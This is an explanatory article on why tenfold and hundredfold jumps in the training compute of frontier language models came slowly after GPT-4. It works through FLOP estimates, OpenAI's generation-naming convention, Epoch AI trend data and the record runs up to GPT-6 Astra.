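# Long intervals between tenfold jumps in the compute used to train frontier AI models

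## Training compute and the gap after GPT-4

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to produce an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Researchers write these large totals in powers of ten, so 2e25 means 2 followed by 25 zeros. OpenAI used roughly 2e25 FLOP in 2022 to train GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023.

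*Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold about every 17 months. Training compute for the leading models after GPT-4 grew more slowly. The first models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP reached the public only in 2025, and no developer has confirmed a training run with a hundred times GPT-4's compute. People disagree about why the interval was so long and whether it is a sign that AI progress has stalled.

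### What counts as training compute

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, and training means adjusting them. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text of trillions of tokens, and its parameters are adjusted to reduce its errors. Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards. For GPT-4 this included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of its answers guide further adjustments. Newer models are also trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Pretraining therefore accounts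 for nearly all the training compute of GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

Running a finished model is called inference. Inference uses compute whenever a model answers a user or generates text to train another model.

The final training run is the computation that directly produces the released model. It excludes the experiments that prepare for it, which can also use a great deal of compute. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) for applying the EU's AI Act also exclude failed experiments, but they count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's own research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) would exclude synthetic data under their main criterion, although they note that the Act's recitals support counting it. If a developer uses a large model to generate training data for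 a small one, the small model's reported compute will therefore differ considerably depending on the rule.

Developers train models on clusters, which are thousands of specialised chips wired together to work on one model at once. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Nvidia introduced the H100 after the A100, the chip on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. The forum post *GPT-4 Predictions* gives the A100's rated speed as 3.12e14 FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, while the European Commission uses 9.89e14 for the H100. An A100 therefore equals a little under a third of an H100-equivalent.

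### The formula, and GPT-4 as an example

Four quantities determine the size of a run:

training compute = number of chips × rated speed per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that a training run achieves. It never gets near 100 percent, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60 percent for language models.

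OpenAI has published none of the four quantities for GPT-4. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. The numbers in circulation come from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. Patel and Wong (2023) compiled them from unnamed sources in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, which was behind a paywall. The numbers were soon posted on Twitter and Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). A summary of the leak by Longport (2023), an investment platform, lists about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36 percent utilisation. The following calculation uses the middle of each range.

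| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 25,000 chips × 3.12e14 FLOP per second | 7.8e18 FLOP per second, rated |
| × 0.34 utilisation | 2.65e18 FLOP per second, achieved |
| × 95 days of 86,400 seconds (8.2 million seconds) | 2.2e25 FLOP |

The low ends of both ranges give 1.9e25 and the high ends 2.4e25. The leaked total is 2.15e25.

A year later, *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), also from SemiAnalysis, gave the same total and duration but put the cluster at about 20,000 A100s. These figures are consistent only if utilisation was 40 to 44 percent, well above the leaked range, so at least one of the factors is wrong or loosely rounded.

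The total can also be estimated without counting chips, from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Training takes about six operations per token for every parameter in use: two to make the prediction, and about four to work out and apply the correction. GPT-4 is reportedly a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the network handle any given token. According to The Decoder, it has 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of them active at a time, and it trained on about 13 trillion tokens. Six operations times 222 billion active parameters times 13 trillion tokens is 1.7e25, and including the layers that all tokens share would bring this closer to the leaked figure. The agreement suggests that the leak is internally consistent, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both sets of numbers have the same origin. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 2.1e25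 and marks the estimate "low-precision". An error of a third in either direction would matter little here, because the dispute is about factors of ten.

### Four ways to a larger run

The formula leaves only four ways to make a run larger: more chips, faster chips, better utilisation or more time. The last two offer limited gains. Raising utilisation from GPT-4's reported 34 percent to 60 percent, the top of the usual range, would less than double the compute. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, and nine months is just under three times GPT-4's 95 days. Reaching both limits would increase compute about fivefold, and in practice a developer should expect much less.

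The rest has to come from hardware. Replacing every A100 in GPT-4's reported cluster with an H100, and changing nothing else, would multiply the total by 3.2, to about 7e25. A tenfold jump under the same conditions takes about 79,000 H100s, and a hundredfold jump about 790,000. These figures are calculated from a leaked baseline, but they show roughly how much hardware a developer has to buy, house and power before the run can start.

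A chip's rated speed depends on the number format. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but using them can make training less stable. Patel and Nishball calculated that 100,000 H100s running for 100 days could deliver about 6e26 FLOP in the 8-bit format at 35 percent utilisation. At 16 bits and 40 percent utilisation, the same cluster would deliver about 3.4e26 FLOP. Claims about what a given cluster can do often differ by about a factor of two because of the number format alone.

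Epoch AI broke down the growth in training compute since 2018 and found that the number of chips per run grew by about 1.7 times a year, training time by 1.5 times and hardware speed by 1.4 times. Utilisation improved by perhaps 1.1 times a year, though this estimate uses data from only 22 models.

### Why developers count in factors of ten

Developers expect larger training runs to give better models because a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token in text it has not seen, falls predictably as compute grows. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that with the best use of a compute budget C, the loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is a cut of 11 percent, and another 11 percent cut takes another factor of ten. A fixed amount of extra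 compute therefore reduces the loss less and less, so it is natural to count progress in orders of magnitude. Many later fits add a floor, in the form L = L∞ + A·C^−α that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out, where L∞ is the loss that would remain however much compute one used. The exponent depends on the form of the curve and on which operations one counts. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares 0.057 from Kaplan's work with 0.155 to 0.178 from Chinchilla, a later DeepMind study. With the Chinchilla values, a tenfold increase in compute removes 30 to 34 percent of the loss above the floor. OpenAI tested such a law with GPT-4 by fitting a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the run had begun. Loss does not directly measure usefulness, however, and OpenAI reported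 that some abilities remained hard to predict.

### The gap

Epoch AI estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. At fivefold growth a year, training compute would have grown by a factor of 25 in the first two years alone. The slower growth is surprising if more compute reliably lowers error, since one would then expect the leading developers to scale up as fast as they could. The list below gives Epoch AI's estimates for some well-known models of the period.

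| Model (developer) | Estimated FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1e25 | 1.0 | Reported hardware and duration |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | 5.0e25 | 2.4 | Benchmark scores and hardware details |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 1.6e25 | 0.8 | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 3.8e25 | 1.8 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.6e25 | 1.7 | Benchmark scores |
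| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8e25 | 1.8 | Parameters and tokens |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.4e25 | 1.6 | Developer's remarks on cost |

Only the Llama estimate in this list rests on parameter and token counts that the developer disclosed. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI often estimated the compute from the model's benchmark scores. When its researchers tested this method on models whose compute they knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5. Any single multiple in the list could therefore be wrong by enough to cross the threefold line, but it would take an unusually large error to hide a tenfold jump.

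The method is also somewhat circular, because it would underestimate the compute of a model that used ten times as much as GPT-4 but gained little from it. The estimates are therefore weak evidence against the view that large runs took place but produced little improvement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has provided some evidence against that view by saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which is hard to reconcile with a very large run.

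The interval may have been a wait, a choice or a limit. It was a wait if developers had committed to larger runs but the clusters were not ready, a choice if they had the chips but preferred to use them in other ways, and a limit if they faced an obstacle that neither money nor a few more years would remove. Different explanations can be true of different companies, or of the same company in different years, and people often confuse them. In June 2024, Patel and Nishball agreed that capabilities had generally stagnated since GPT-4, and blamed the fact that nobody had been able to greatly increase the compute behind a single model. That seems to describe a wait, but they also observed that OpenAI had obtained more compute in the meantime and had used most of it for smaller models that were cheaper to run, which sounds more like a choice.

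By the end of 2025, a shortage of chips in one place could no longer explain the absence of a tenfold jump. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. If the whole site had trained one model at the same utilisation, it could have passed ten times GPT-4's compute within about two weeks, but it would not have reached a hundred times within the 90 to 100 days.

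## The hundredfold step between model generations

The hundredfold convention comes from the version numbers of OpenAI's GPT models. Each whole number marks a new generation, which people expect to use about 100 times the training compute of the one before. A half-number such as GPT-4.5 then stands for a tenfold increase, because two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one.

### Two ratios

Only three GPT models have compute figures good enough to test the convention, and three models give two steps.

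| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Multiple of the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 1.6e21 (inferred) | |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.14e23 | about 200 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2e25 | about 65 |

The figures for GPT-3 and GPT-4 come from Epoch AI. The GPT-2 figure follows from a statement in *GPT-4 Predictions* that GPT-3 used about 200 times as much compute as GPT-2.

GPT-3's total is the most certain of the three because anyone can check it by multiplying six operations by 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15e23 FLOP. GPT-2's is the least certain. The AI newsletter Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, equates 1e27 FLOP with a million GPT-2 runs, which would make GPT-2 about 1e21 FLOP and the first ratio more than 300. The table in *GPT-4 Predictions* lists 1.5 billion parameters and 15 billion tokens for GPT-2. One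 pass through that much text takes only 1.35e20 FLOP, so the ratio of 200 is right only if the model went through its text about a dozen times. By any of these figures, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was well above a hundredfold.

The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was probably less than hundredfold. A hundredfold increase would have required 3.1e25 FLOP, which is about 1.5 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and well above 2.4e25, the high end of the leaked ranges.

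The hundredfold convention rests on two ratios, neither of which is 100. Their geometric mean, the right average for factors, is about 115, so 100 is a fair round number for the pair. But two steps are very little evidence about the size of a third.

The two steps also took very different amounts of time. GPT-3 came out less than a year and a half after GPT-2, so compute grew at least fortyfold a year. GPT-4 came out 34 months after GPT-3 and used 67 times as much compute, which is growth of about 4.4-fold a year. OpenAI could move so fast the first time because the runs were small compared with existing hardware, which would not be true of a hundredfold step from GPT-4. *GPT-4 Predictions* estimates that GPT-3 needed about 2,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips for 30 days, and in May 2020, around the time of GPT-3's release, Microsoft announced a machine with 10,000 graphics chips for OpenAI.

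### Who stated the convention, and whether OpenAI adopted it

Before GPT-4 came out, outsiders did not assume that its training compute would be a hundred times GPT-3's. *GPT-4 Predictions*, written early in 2023, estimated the compute from hardware, assuming 2,000 to 15,000 A100s running for one to six months. Its median forecast was 5.6e24 FLOP, or 18 times GPT-3's compute. GPT-4 appears to have used almost four times the forecast amount.

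In July 2023 Patel and Wong wrote that OpenAI had wanted to scale up a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but that cost was an obstacle. They thought that a dense model, in which every parameter works on every token, would not scale further, and they presented GPT-4's mixture-of-experts design as the solution. The opening of their article gives no source for the hundredfold aim. If that was the aim, the leaked numbers suggest that OpenAI achieved about two thirds of the intended increase.

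By April 2024, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had written in a post reproduced by Wccftech that each half-version since GPT-1 had brought about ten times more compute. At that rate, GPT-5 would need about 100 times GPT-4's compute, or about a million H100s for three months, and he doubted that OpenAI had them. On the ratios above, the average half-step was about 14-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and about 8-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Tenfold is a reasonable summary of those figures, though it makes the pattern look more regular than it was.

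Another rule measures the step between generations in money. Astral Codex Ten's *Sam Altman wants $7 trillion* put the training cost of GPT-2 at $40,000, GPT-3 at $4 million and GPT-4 at $100 million, and added a guess of $2.5 billion for GPT-5, which it called extremely unreliable. On these numbers, each model cost 25 to 100 times as much as the last. The post used an average of 30 to extend the series to $75 billion for GPT-6 and $2 trillion for GPT-7. Cost grows more slowly than compute because each operation gets cheaper. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, compute rose about 65-fold and cost, on these numbers, 25-fold. Someone who says that a generation is "30 times" the last, meaning cost, may therefore agree about the hardware with someone who says "100 times", meaning compute.

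Most of the evidence from inside OpenAI dates from early 2025, around the release of GPT-4.5. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told an audience at the University of Tokyo that each GPT number had been very close to a hundredfold step, and he described this as true of the period when OpenAI only did pretraining. On the day of the release, Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, asked Chen why the model was not GPT-5. Chen answered that OpenAI tries to keep its names in line with the trend. He said the company can predict how much a model should improve with an order of magnitude more compute and efficiency improvements, and that the new model matched what a 4.5 would be.

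That rule is looser than Hendrycks's. Chen compared the model with a predicted level of performance and counted efficiency as well as compute.

The plainest statement of this convention comes from a video about GPT-4.5's pretraining that OpenAI published in April 2025. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes an unnamed speaker in the video as saying that OpenAI "kind of used the convention" that a new whole number means a hundredfold increase. In the same video, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, described the team as aiming for another tenfold jump. In September 2025, Epoch AI presented the convention as a historical fact and named GPT-5 as the exception.

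OpenAI did use the convention, informally in speech and as a guide to naming. These remarks do not commit the company to following it for future models, and "kind of" probably describes the convention's status accurately. When its staff explained the convention in public, OpenAI was about to drop it and had already announced a different plan for GPT-5. According to Thompson, who keeps a chronology of OpenAI's models, the company said on 12 February 2025, two weeks before GPT-4.5 came out, that GPT-5 would be a system integrating several of its technologies, including the reasoning model o3.

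It isn't certain that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had early access, wrote that it "saw 10X more pretraining compute than GPT4" and that everything was a little better, in ways that were hard to point to (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*). Epoch AI lists the model at 6.4e25 FLOP, only three times GPT-4, but it inferred this from benchmark scores, which can lead it to underestimate the compute of a large run that brought only small gains.

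The model's size gives another rough check. Fortune (2025) reports outside estimates of up to 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 and up to 4 or 5 trillion for GPT-4.5. If OpenAI increased the training data in proportion to the parameters and used the same share of the parameters for each token, compute grew by the square of the increase in parameters, or 5 to 8 times. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* says "possibly 10x", but its figure is inferred from OpenAI's general remark that every order of magnitude brings new capabilities, so it adds no independent support. The statements by OpenAI's staff deserve the most weight because they had access to the real number. A tenfold step seems more likely than a threefold one, but Tootoonchian was describing a target, and the company has not published a total.

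### How long a step takes

The time a step should take depends on its size and on how fast training compute grows. Suppose compute grows by a factor g each year. After t years it has grown by g^t, and a step of size R is complete when g^t = R. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = ln R / ln g

For a hundredfold step at fivefold growth, this is 4.605 / 1.609, or 2.9 years. The table works out other cases, in years.

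| Yearly growth | Tenfold step | 65-fold step | Hundredfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 5x | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 3.3x | 1.9 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 2.5x | 2.5 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

The fivefold row uses Epoch AI's trend for the largest training runs. The two rows below it use growth rates from *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's page of research on the subject. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The tenfold row shows the rate that a hundredfold step every two years would require.

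The hundredfold step is a loose convention, but its exact size affects the time between generations much less than the growth rate does. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 65-fold step takes only about three months less than a hundredfold one. Halving the growth rate to 2.5-fold a year adds more than two years to the hundredfold step.

The growth rate is also open to dispute. In its analysis of frontier models, Epoch AI reports that the trend is noticeably faster under its newer definition of "frontier" than under its older one. In a February 2022 paper, it had found slower growth among large-scale models between 2016 and 2022, and Lohn, analyzing Epoch's data in 2023, found that growth at the frontier had slowed after about 2017.

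There is also reason to expect any measured rate to fall, because part of the past growth came from longer training runs, which developers can't keep extending indefinitely. The other factors in Epoch AI's breakdown of growth since 2018 multiply to only 2.6-fold a year. If those factors kept their old rates and run length stopped growing, a hundredfold step would take nearly five years. This is probably too pessimistic, since developers have been buying chips faster than the breakdown implies, but sustaining fivefold annual growth would require other factors to grow faster once runs stop getting longer.

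Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, reached a similar view of the timetable. He told Transformer that a model a hundred times larger every two years would need capacity to grow tenfold a year, which he called unrealistic. One every three years might be feasible, he thought, though that still takes roughly fivefold growth a year, which is ambitious. (The exact figure for three years is 4.6.)

You also expected no new pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. Such a run would use about 48 times as much compute as GPT-4. Since 2027 begins 3.8 years after GPT-4's release and ends 4.8 years after it, the formula puts the growth implied by You's date at between 2.2-fold and 2.8-fold a year. This rate is for pretraining alone, but it is closer to the growth in chip sales than to the fivefold trend.

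Epoch AI recalls that many people expected a model called GPT-5 much sooner, as early as November 2023, eight months after GPT-4. A hundredfold increase in compute over those eight months would have meant growth of a thousandfold a year. Even a release at the end of 2024 would have required compute to grow about thirteenfold a year, more than You considered realistic and far more than OpenAI had managed between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

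Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the fivefold trend puts a tenfold run, at 2e26 FLOP, in August 2024 and a hundredfold run, at 2e27, in late January 2026. These dates assume that GPT-4 was on the trend line and that the delay between training a model and releasing it stays the same. If GPT-4 was ahead of the trend, both dates should be later. Subject to these assumptions, the trend did not predict a hundredfold model in 2024 or 2025, so the absence of one needs no special explanation. But the tenfold step was late for reasons the trend does not explain, since GPT-4.5 came out six months after the date for a 2e26 run, even assuming it used ten times GPT-4's compute.

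### Objections to the convention

Raw compute leaves out better algorithms and data. Effective compute, which multiplies training compute by the gains from both, is closer to what Chen described, and it grows faster. That faster growth does not necessarily mean that generations should arrive sooner than the table shows.

The conclusion follows only if one measures growth in effective compute but the step in raw compute. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms double the value of each operation every year. If raw compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute then grows tenfold, and a hundredfold step seems to take two years instead of 2.9. But past steps are also larger when measured in effective compute. Over the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the same yearly doubling would have multiplied the step by about seven, from 67-fold to about 480-fold. At tenfold annual growth,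 a 480-fold step takes 2.7 years, about as long as a 67-fold step takes in raw compute at fivefold growth, so most of the apparent saving disappears.

Effective compute matters to developers who care about results, because better algorithms let them reach a given level of performance with a smaller run, and perhaps give a model the next generation number without waiting for more hardware. Raw compute is still the right unit for estimating how many chips and how much power a run needs.

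The size of a jump also depends on whether post-training compute is counted. Karpathy's tenfold figure was for pretraining, and Altman tied the hundredfold pattern to the time when OpenAI did only pretraining. The distinction made no practical difference when post-training took about a hundredth as much compute as pretraining, but it does once developers use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning. A model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and an equal amount of post-training compute would be ten times GPT-4 if only pretraining is counted and about twenty times if both are. That factor of two equals about five months of growth if compute increases fivefold a year.

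A wider count of compute includes experiments as well as the final training run. Epoch AI estimates, from projections reported by The Information, that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. It therefore thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller. The total is the better measure of whether OpenAI was still investing in scale. The hundredfold convention describes only final training runs, and the interval formula applies to them as long as compute is counted the same way for both generations.

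The most serious difficulty is that developers don't have to follow a rule inferred from past releases. A developer can choose a model's name after seeing how good it is, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably also an attempt to develop GPT-5. If so, the convention partly confirms itself, because developers give a half-number to a large run that disappoints and save the whole number for a better model.

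Other companies seem never to have followed the convention. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok-3 used about 15 times as much compute as Grok-2, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used perhaps 9 times as much as Claude 3 Opus, though Epoch AI calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Its preliminary estimate for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, made while the model was still in training, was only 1.4 times its estimate for Llama 3.1 405B.

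## The largest run compared with the trend line

Epoch AI's figure of fivefold growth a year describes a group of large models. It does not predict what any one company will release or directly show how much compute the best model of the day used. People who argue about whether scaling has slowed often compare numbers from different series without noticing.

### Record, trend line and best model

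The record run is the largest training run publicly known or estimated up to a given date. Its compute stays flat for months, then jumps when a developer releases a model trained with more compute.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* selects the 42 language models released since 2020 that ranked among the five largest by training compute when they came out. The trend line is a straight line fitted to the logarithms of their compute. It gives a single growth rate for the whole period, so the trend would look smooth even if developers had done nothing for a year.

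A new best-performing model can use less training compute than an earlier one. GPT-5 was a new state of the art when OpenAI released it in August 2025, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5.

According to Epoch AI, the largest training run as of summer 2025 had used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4, while most state-of-the-art models had used less than three times as much. Epoch explains the difference by noting that the largest models aren't necessarily the best. It cites Llama 4 Behemoth as a large model that did not clearly beat its rivals, but this is a weak example because Epoch's own preliminary estimate puts Behemoth at only 2.5 times GPT-4's compute. The general point still holds, so the threefold figure isn't evidence that developers had stopped building larger models.

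The trend line also reacts slowly to new data, so the fitted growth rate can stay fairly close to its earlier value for some time after the newest models have fallen behind. In a hypothetical series where compute grew fivefold a year for five years and then stayed flat for a sixth, with models spread evenly over the period, an ordinary straight-line fit through all six years would still give growth of 4.4-fold a year. If the last two of the six years were flat, the fit would give 3.3-fold.

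A record run should normally lie above the fitted line. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a median of only three notable models a year have historically used more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. A group of five will therefore often include models with a tenth of the record's compute or less, and these pull the line down. The fairer test compares growth rates by starting from an earlier record, GPT-4, and calculating how much compute fivefold annual growth would have predicted by the date of each later record.

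### The record since GPT-4

The table lists the record runs after GPT-4 and the most important near-records. The estimates and confidence labels come from Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP, except for Grok 4, which is not on that list. Its figure comes from Epoch AI's summary of its main findings. The last column is calculated from fivefold growth a year, starting at GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023.

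| Model | Released | Estimated FLOP | Confidence | Multiple of GPT-4 | Multiple on the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | Low-precision | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (record) | December 2023 | 5.0e25 | Low-precision | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | High-precision | 1.8 | 8.9 |
| Grok-3 (record) | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | High-precision | 22 | 22 |
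| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4e25 | Low-precision | 3 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5e26 | Speculative, probably 5e25 to 2e26 | 7 | 34 |
| Grok 4 (record) | July 2025 | about 5e26 | Significant uncertainty | 24 | 42 |

The gap between the largest run and the trend line depends heavily on the date of the comparison. The day before xAI released Grok-3, the largest run was still Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 2.4 times GPT-4's training compute, while the trend line had reached 22 times. Grok-3 also used 22 times GPT-4's compute, closing a gap that had been growing for almost two years.

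Grok 4 barely raised the record. Epoch AI's estimates for Grok-3 and Grok 4 differ by less than a tenth, which is less than the likely error in either. At the launch, xAI presented Grok 4 as having the same pretraining compute as Grok-3, so any increase came from reinforcement learning. The trend line nearly doubled in the five months between the two models. Grok 4 reached a multiple of 24 about four months later than fivefold annual growth would have, a modest delay. Epoch AI gives the growth rate a 90 percent range of fourfold to sixfold, and fourfold growth would have produced a multiple of 25 by July 2025, which puts Grok 4 at the bottom edge of the trend.

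These comparisons depend on GPT-4 being a fair starting point. In 2024, Epoch AI started instead from GPT-3 in May 2020 and projected growth of fourfold to fivefold a year. This gives 1e25 to 3e25 FLOP by GPT-4's release and 4e25 to 8e25 by Gemini Ultra's, and both models fell inside those ranges. Extending the same calculation to July 2025 gives about 3.8e26 to 1.2e27 FLOP. Grok 4 is also inside that range, but much closer to the lower end. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the record grew about 4.2-fold a year.

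Release dates also distort the comparison. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalls in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022 and that OpenAI waited about six months to launch it. If developers released later models sooner after training, the interval between training runs was longer than the interval between releases. An extra half-year would multiply the compute expected from the trend by 2.2, putting the largest run further below the trend line by the same factor.

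The table is also incomplete, because Epoch AI gives no compute figures for OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-4.1 or Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro, though it believes all five used more than 1e25 FLOP. Google has been able to afford very large runs throughout this period, but its most recent language model with an estimate is Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even if the largest models of any period are probably public, as Epoch AI argues, their compute can remain secret, so a model without an estimate could have used more than Grok-3.

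### Estimating a run from the outside

For every model in the table except Llama 3.1 405B, analysts have to work from hardware, money or test scores.

The hardware method uses the formula for the size of a run. For Grok-3, Epoch AI combined the training time and the available chips with published statements by xAI and Musk. For Grok 4, Epoch AI started from the Grok-3 figures, assumed how far xAI had scaled up, and estimated 246 million H100-hours at a cost of about $490 million. Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are often vague.

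Those chip-hours can be used to check the figure of 5e26 FLOP. An H100 running at its full rated 16-bit speed for 246 million hours would perform 8.8e26 FLOP, so a total of 5e26 implies 57 percent utilisation. That is near the top of the usual range for language models and far above GPT-4's reported level. At 35 to 40 percent, the same hours give only 3.1e26 to 3.5e26 FLOP, or 15 to 17 times GPT-4's compute. If xAI did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, 5e26 would be more typical, since it is only 29 percent of what the chips could do at their full 8-bit speed. Because the number format is unknown, a reasonable range for Grok 4's compute is 15 to 24 times GPT-4's, perhaps a little more.

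Epoch AI estimates a model's unknown training compute from its scores on standard tests. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute it knows, then finds the compute that matches the model's score. The estimate is the median across all the tests. Newer models score higher for the same compute, so the curves use only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

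The errors in Epoch AI's test of this method varied widely from model to model. The method gave 2.6e25 for Llama 3.1 405B, whose true figure is 3.8e25, and 3.4e24 for the Chinese model Qwen-2, whose true figure is 3.0e24. It did much worse on DeepSeek-v2, another Chinese model, giving 4.6e24 instead of 1.0e24. DeepSeek's developers had got unusually good results from little compute, which led the method to overestimate how much they had used.

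No model in this test used more than 3.8e25 FLOP, so the errors for larger models could be worse. An S-shaped curve flattens as scores approach 100 percent, where a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute. The estimate of 6.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 is in this uncertain region. Even the errors measured on smaller models, which ranged up to a factor of five, are large enough for the estimate to be consistent with the tenfold increase over GPT-4 that Andrej Karpathy described.

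GPT-4.5's compute can also be checked against its cost. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply about 1e18 FLOP per dollar. Its article on GPT-5 used a rounded $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining and expected the full cost to be slightly below Grok 4's, or near $490 million. At Grok 4's rate, $200 million buys about 2e26 FLOP, and the full cost buys more than twice that. Epoch AI's cost figures are therefore hard to reconcile with the compute it lists for GPT-4.5, and they agree better with what OpenAI's staff said. Even at 2e26 FLOP, GPT-4.5 would not have broken Grok-3's record.

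In an article in early 2025, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a 1e26-class model. He issued a correction after Anthropic contacted him to say that the model would not count as a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (reproduced in Willison, 2025). From that cost, Epoch AI estimated a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP, with a central estimate of 3.4e25. At Grok 4's price per operation, $30 million would buy about 3e25 FLOP, which is close to Epoch AI's central estimate.

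The first guess at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute was roughly three times too high. The model was new and performed well, which in an earlier period would have been fair evidence of a larger run. The correction relies on Anthropic's statement that training cost "a few tens of millions" of dollars, which leaves the compute uncertain by a factor of two or more. But a company would find it hard to describe a run of Grok-3's size that way.

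### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, fourteen months after Grok 4. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI said the model came from its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip most developers use to train their models) at its Stargate site in Texas. Brockman told Stratechery that it was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, doesn't include a chip count or a compute figure.

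Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described the hardware as roughly 100,000 or more "Grace Blackwell NVLink72", a rack that holds 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) interprets this as 100,000 racks in its text but gives 100,000 GPUs in its headline. The headline must be right, because 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million chips, equal to about 18 million H100s, and the largest data centre on Epoch AI's dashboard in November 2026 had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

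Huang has a reason to advertise the size of the run. The Next Web (2026) notes that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and that Astra's training serves as a reference sale for Nvidia's chips. His figure matches OpenAI's, but the companies are business partners, and no outsider seems to have confirmed it.

The training site is probably Abilene. According to *GPT 6*, a web page that collects news about the model, Sam Altman said on 12 March 2026 that OpenAI was training what he thought would be the world's best model at its first site there. The page's guess is that he meant GPT-6, but he may have meant GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained that model at Abilene too, on Blackwell systems, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone*.

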